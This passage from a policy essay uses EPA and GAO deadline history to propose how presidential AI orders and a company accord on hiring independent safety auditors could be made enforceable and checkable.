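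Courts can sometimes stop the White House from causing a delay. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that OMB had to finish its executive-order review of EPA's waste rules in time for EPA to meet its statutory deadlines.

A President can't put a deadline under court supervision by signing an order, because outsiders generally can't sue over a date that he sets. He could ask an agency to put the date in a binding rule, which courts can enforce, but writing the rule would usually take longer than doing the task.

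### Public reporting and outside audit

A President can order agencies to publish what they have finished and when they finished it. This takes little effort and would answer many questions about the AI orders of 2025 and 2026 that outsiders could not. Publicity can also prompt late agencies to act, as it did after the Stanford study of agencies' AI lists.

Internal agency reports may also help. In its audit of the Superfund law, GAO suggested that EPA could improve compliance by preparing regular reports on its deadlines and having the head of the agency follow up.

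But GAO can't make an agency follow its advice. It once recommended that EPA collect data on groundwater monitoring at waste sites that were closing. EPA instead told its offices to deal with the worst sites first, and GAO marked the recommendation "Closed – Not Implemented".

Trackers can also measure the wrong thing. EPA aimed to have 90% of waste facilities complying with certain safety rules by 1989. But it did not hold its regional offices to that goal, and mainly checked whether they acted against the violations they found. GAO found that compliance at land disposal sites was about 50%. A tracker for AI policy could similarly record that officials had signed a testing agreement, but not whether they had tested anything.

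People running a public tracker can't check whether the June 2026 order's classified benchmark met its deadline, though GAO or a congressional committee could publish a finding that says only whether it existed by then. Outsiders checking the companies' promises under the September accord depend on what the companies choose to publish.

### Money and staff

When EPA missed deadlines in the 1984 law, the head of its solid waste office told GAO that a major reason was a lack of resources. She had stopped work on listing several chemicals as hazardous because it would have required too many staff for too little benefit. The FDA gave a similar explanation for its late food-safety rules. Agencies have a reason to blame their budgets, but the vehicle safety agency also finished more rules after Congress gave it extra money.

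CAISSI, the US testing centre for AI, has a similar problem, with a budget of about $10 million a year. The Atlantic Council called the centre underfunded in July 2026 and argued that it would have to grow before it could lead the government's safety reviews. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure), the whole budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Giving the centre another 60-day task without more staff would probably delay its other work.

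A President can move people between agencies and ask Congress for money, but he can't spend money Congress hasn't provided. An order could at least name the staff and budget for each task that has a deadline. Officials would then have to deal with any shortage before the deadline, instead of citing it afterwards as the reason they were late.

### Narrow tasks and interim guidance

Kennedy found that agencies respond more often to orders that name them and ask for a specific product. They are less likely to meet deadlines for open-ended work. By 1988, EPA had completed only 7 of the 24 tasks with deadlines on identifying hazardous wastes. Many of the 24 required it to work out which substances were dangerous. Writing tests for frontier models is similarly open-ended, so a single deadline to "develop" the tests is risky.

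A President can divide such work into smaller steps. The June order could have required the NSA to run a draft benchmark on three existing models by 1 August and send the results to the congressional intelligence committees. The committees could then have checked whether the tests worked on real models. But officials may choose steps because they are easy to check, and neglect harder work that matters more.

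When nobody yet knows the right answer, an agency can issue interim guidance with a fixed date for revising it. The 1984 waste law used several temporary rules, including one that banned companies from putting bulk liquid waste in salt caverns until EPA had found the practice safe and set standards for it, according to the U.S. Code. The ban gave the public some protection however long EPA took.

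Presidents can do the same with guidance, but they need to decide what happens if the revision is late. If the old guidance expires first, agencies have none, as may have happened with the rules on AI in national security systems in 2026. It is safer to keep the old version in force and require the agency to publish, by the revision date, either a new version or a signed statement explaining why it kept the old one.

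### A redrafted commitment

Under the September accord, each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The date is clear, but a company could hire the consulting arm of its accountants to review a few policies and say it had complied. A version that a stranger could check might read:

> By 31 December 2026, the company will sign a contract with an auditor that it does not own and that has sold it nothing except safety testing since January 2025. The contract will give the auditor the company's safety test results, and access to every new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at least 30 days before release. The auditor will publish a first report by 30 June 2027, omitting only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. By 5 January 2027, the company will publish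 the auditor's name, the signing date, and the clauses on access, reporting and termination. By 20 January 2027, a named federal research centre will read the full contract and publish a finding of "kept", "kept late" or "not kept". If the finding is "not kept", the company will give CAISSI access to each new model above the 10²⁶ threshold for 30 days before release, until the research centre confirms that the company has a qualifying auditor.

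A company that signed on 4 January would be late. A company that hired its accounting firm's consulting arm would not comply, because that firm had sold it other services. A company that already works with an outside safety tester could use the same one if the contract met the terms.

The research centre could be one that Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists paper for assessing the government's tests, such as MITRE or the Institute for Defense Analyses. But these centres work for the Defense Department, which has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so a laboratory that works for another department might be more acceptable.

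The companies would have to agree to the penalty in advance. The White House task force that negotiated the December dates has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't impose one. A company that broke its promise to hire an auditor might also refuse to hand over its models. If the terms were part of a contract with the government, a court could probably enforce them. Otherwise, a company that refused would face only publicity and the administration's displeasure.

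The redraft would cost the companies more than the current wording. If each auditor assigned ten specialists at an assumed $400,000 a year each, the six companies would together pay $24 million a year, more than twice CAISSI's budget. Large developers can afford this, but they may worry more that a 30-day review could delay a release, that an auditor's staff could leak secrets, and that people suing the company could use a critical report in court. The independence rule would also exclude some of the firms that know the company best.

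The government would spend little directly, since a few lawyers and engineers could read six contracts in two weeks. CAISSI would need more staff if several companies failed to hire an auditor and it had to examine their models itself. Officials could also no longer call a weak result a success, and a President who wanted good relations with a company could not quietly excuse that company.

The White House could also drive away some of the six signatories if it insisted on these stricter terms. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even the looser accord. Officials could reduce the risk of losing signatories by dropping the 30-day access but keeping the publication and the independent check, which would still let outsiders see whether each company had hired an auditor.
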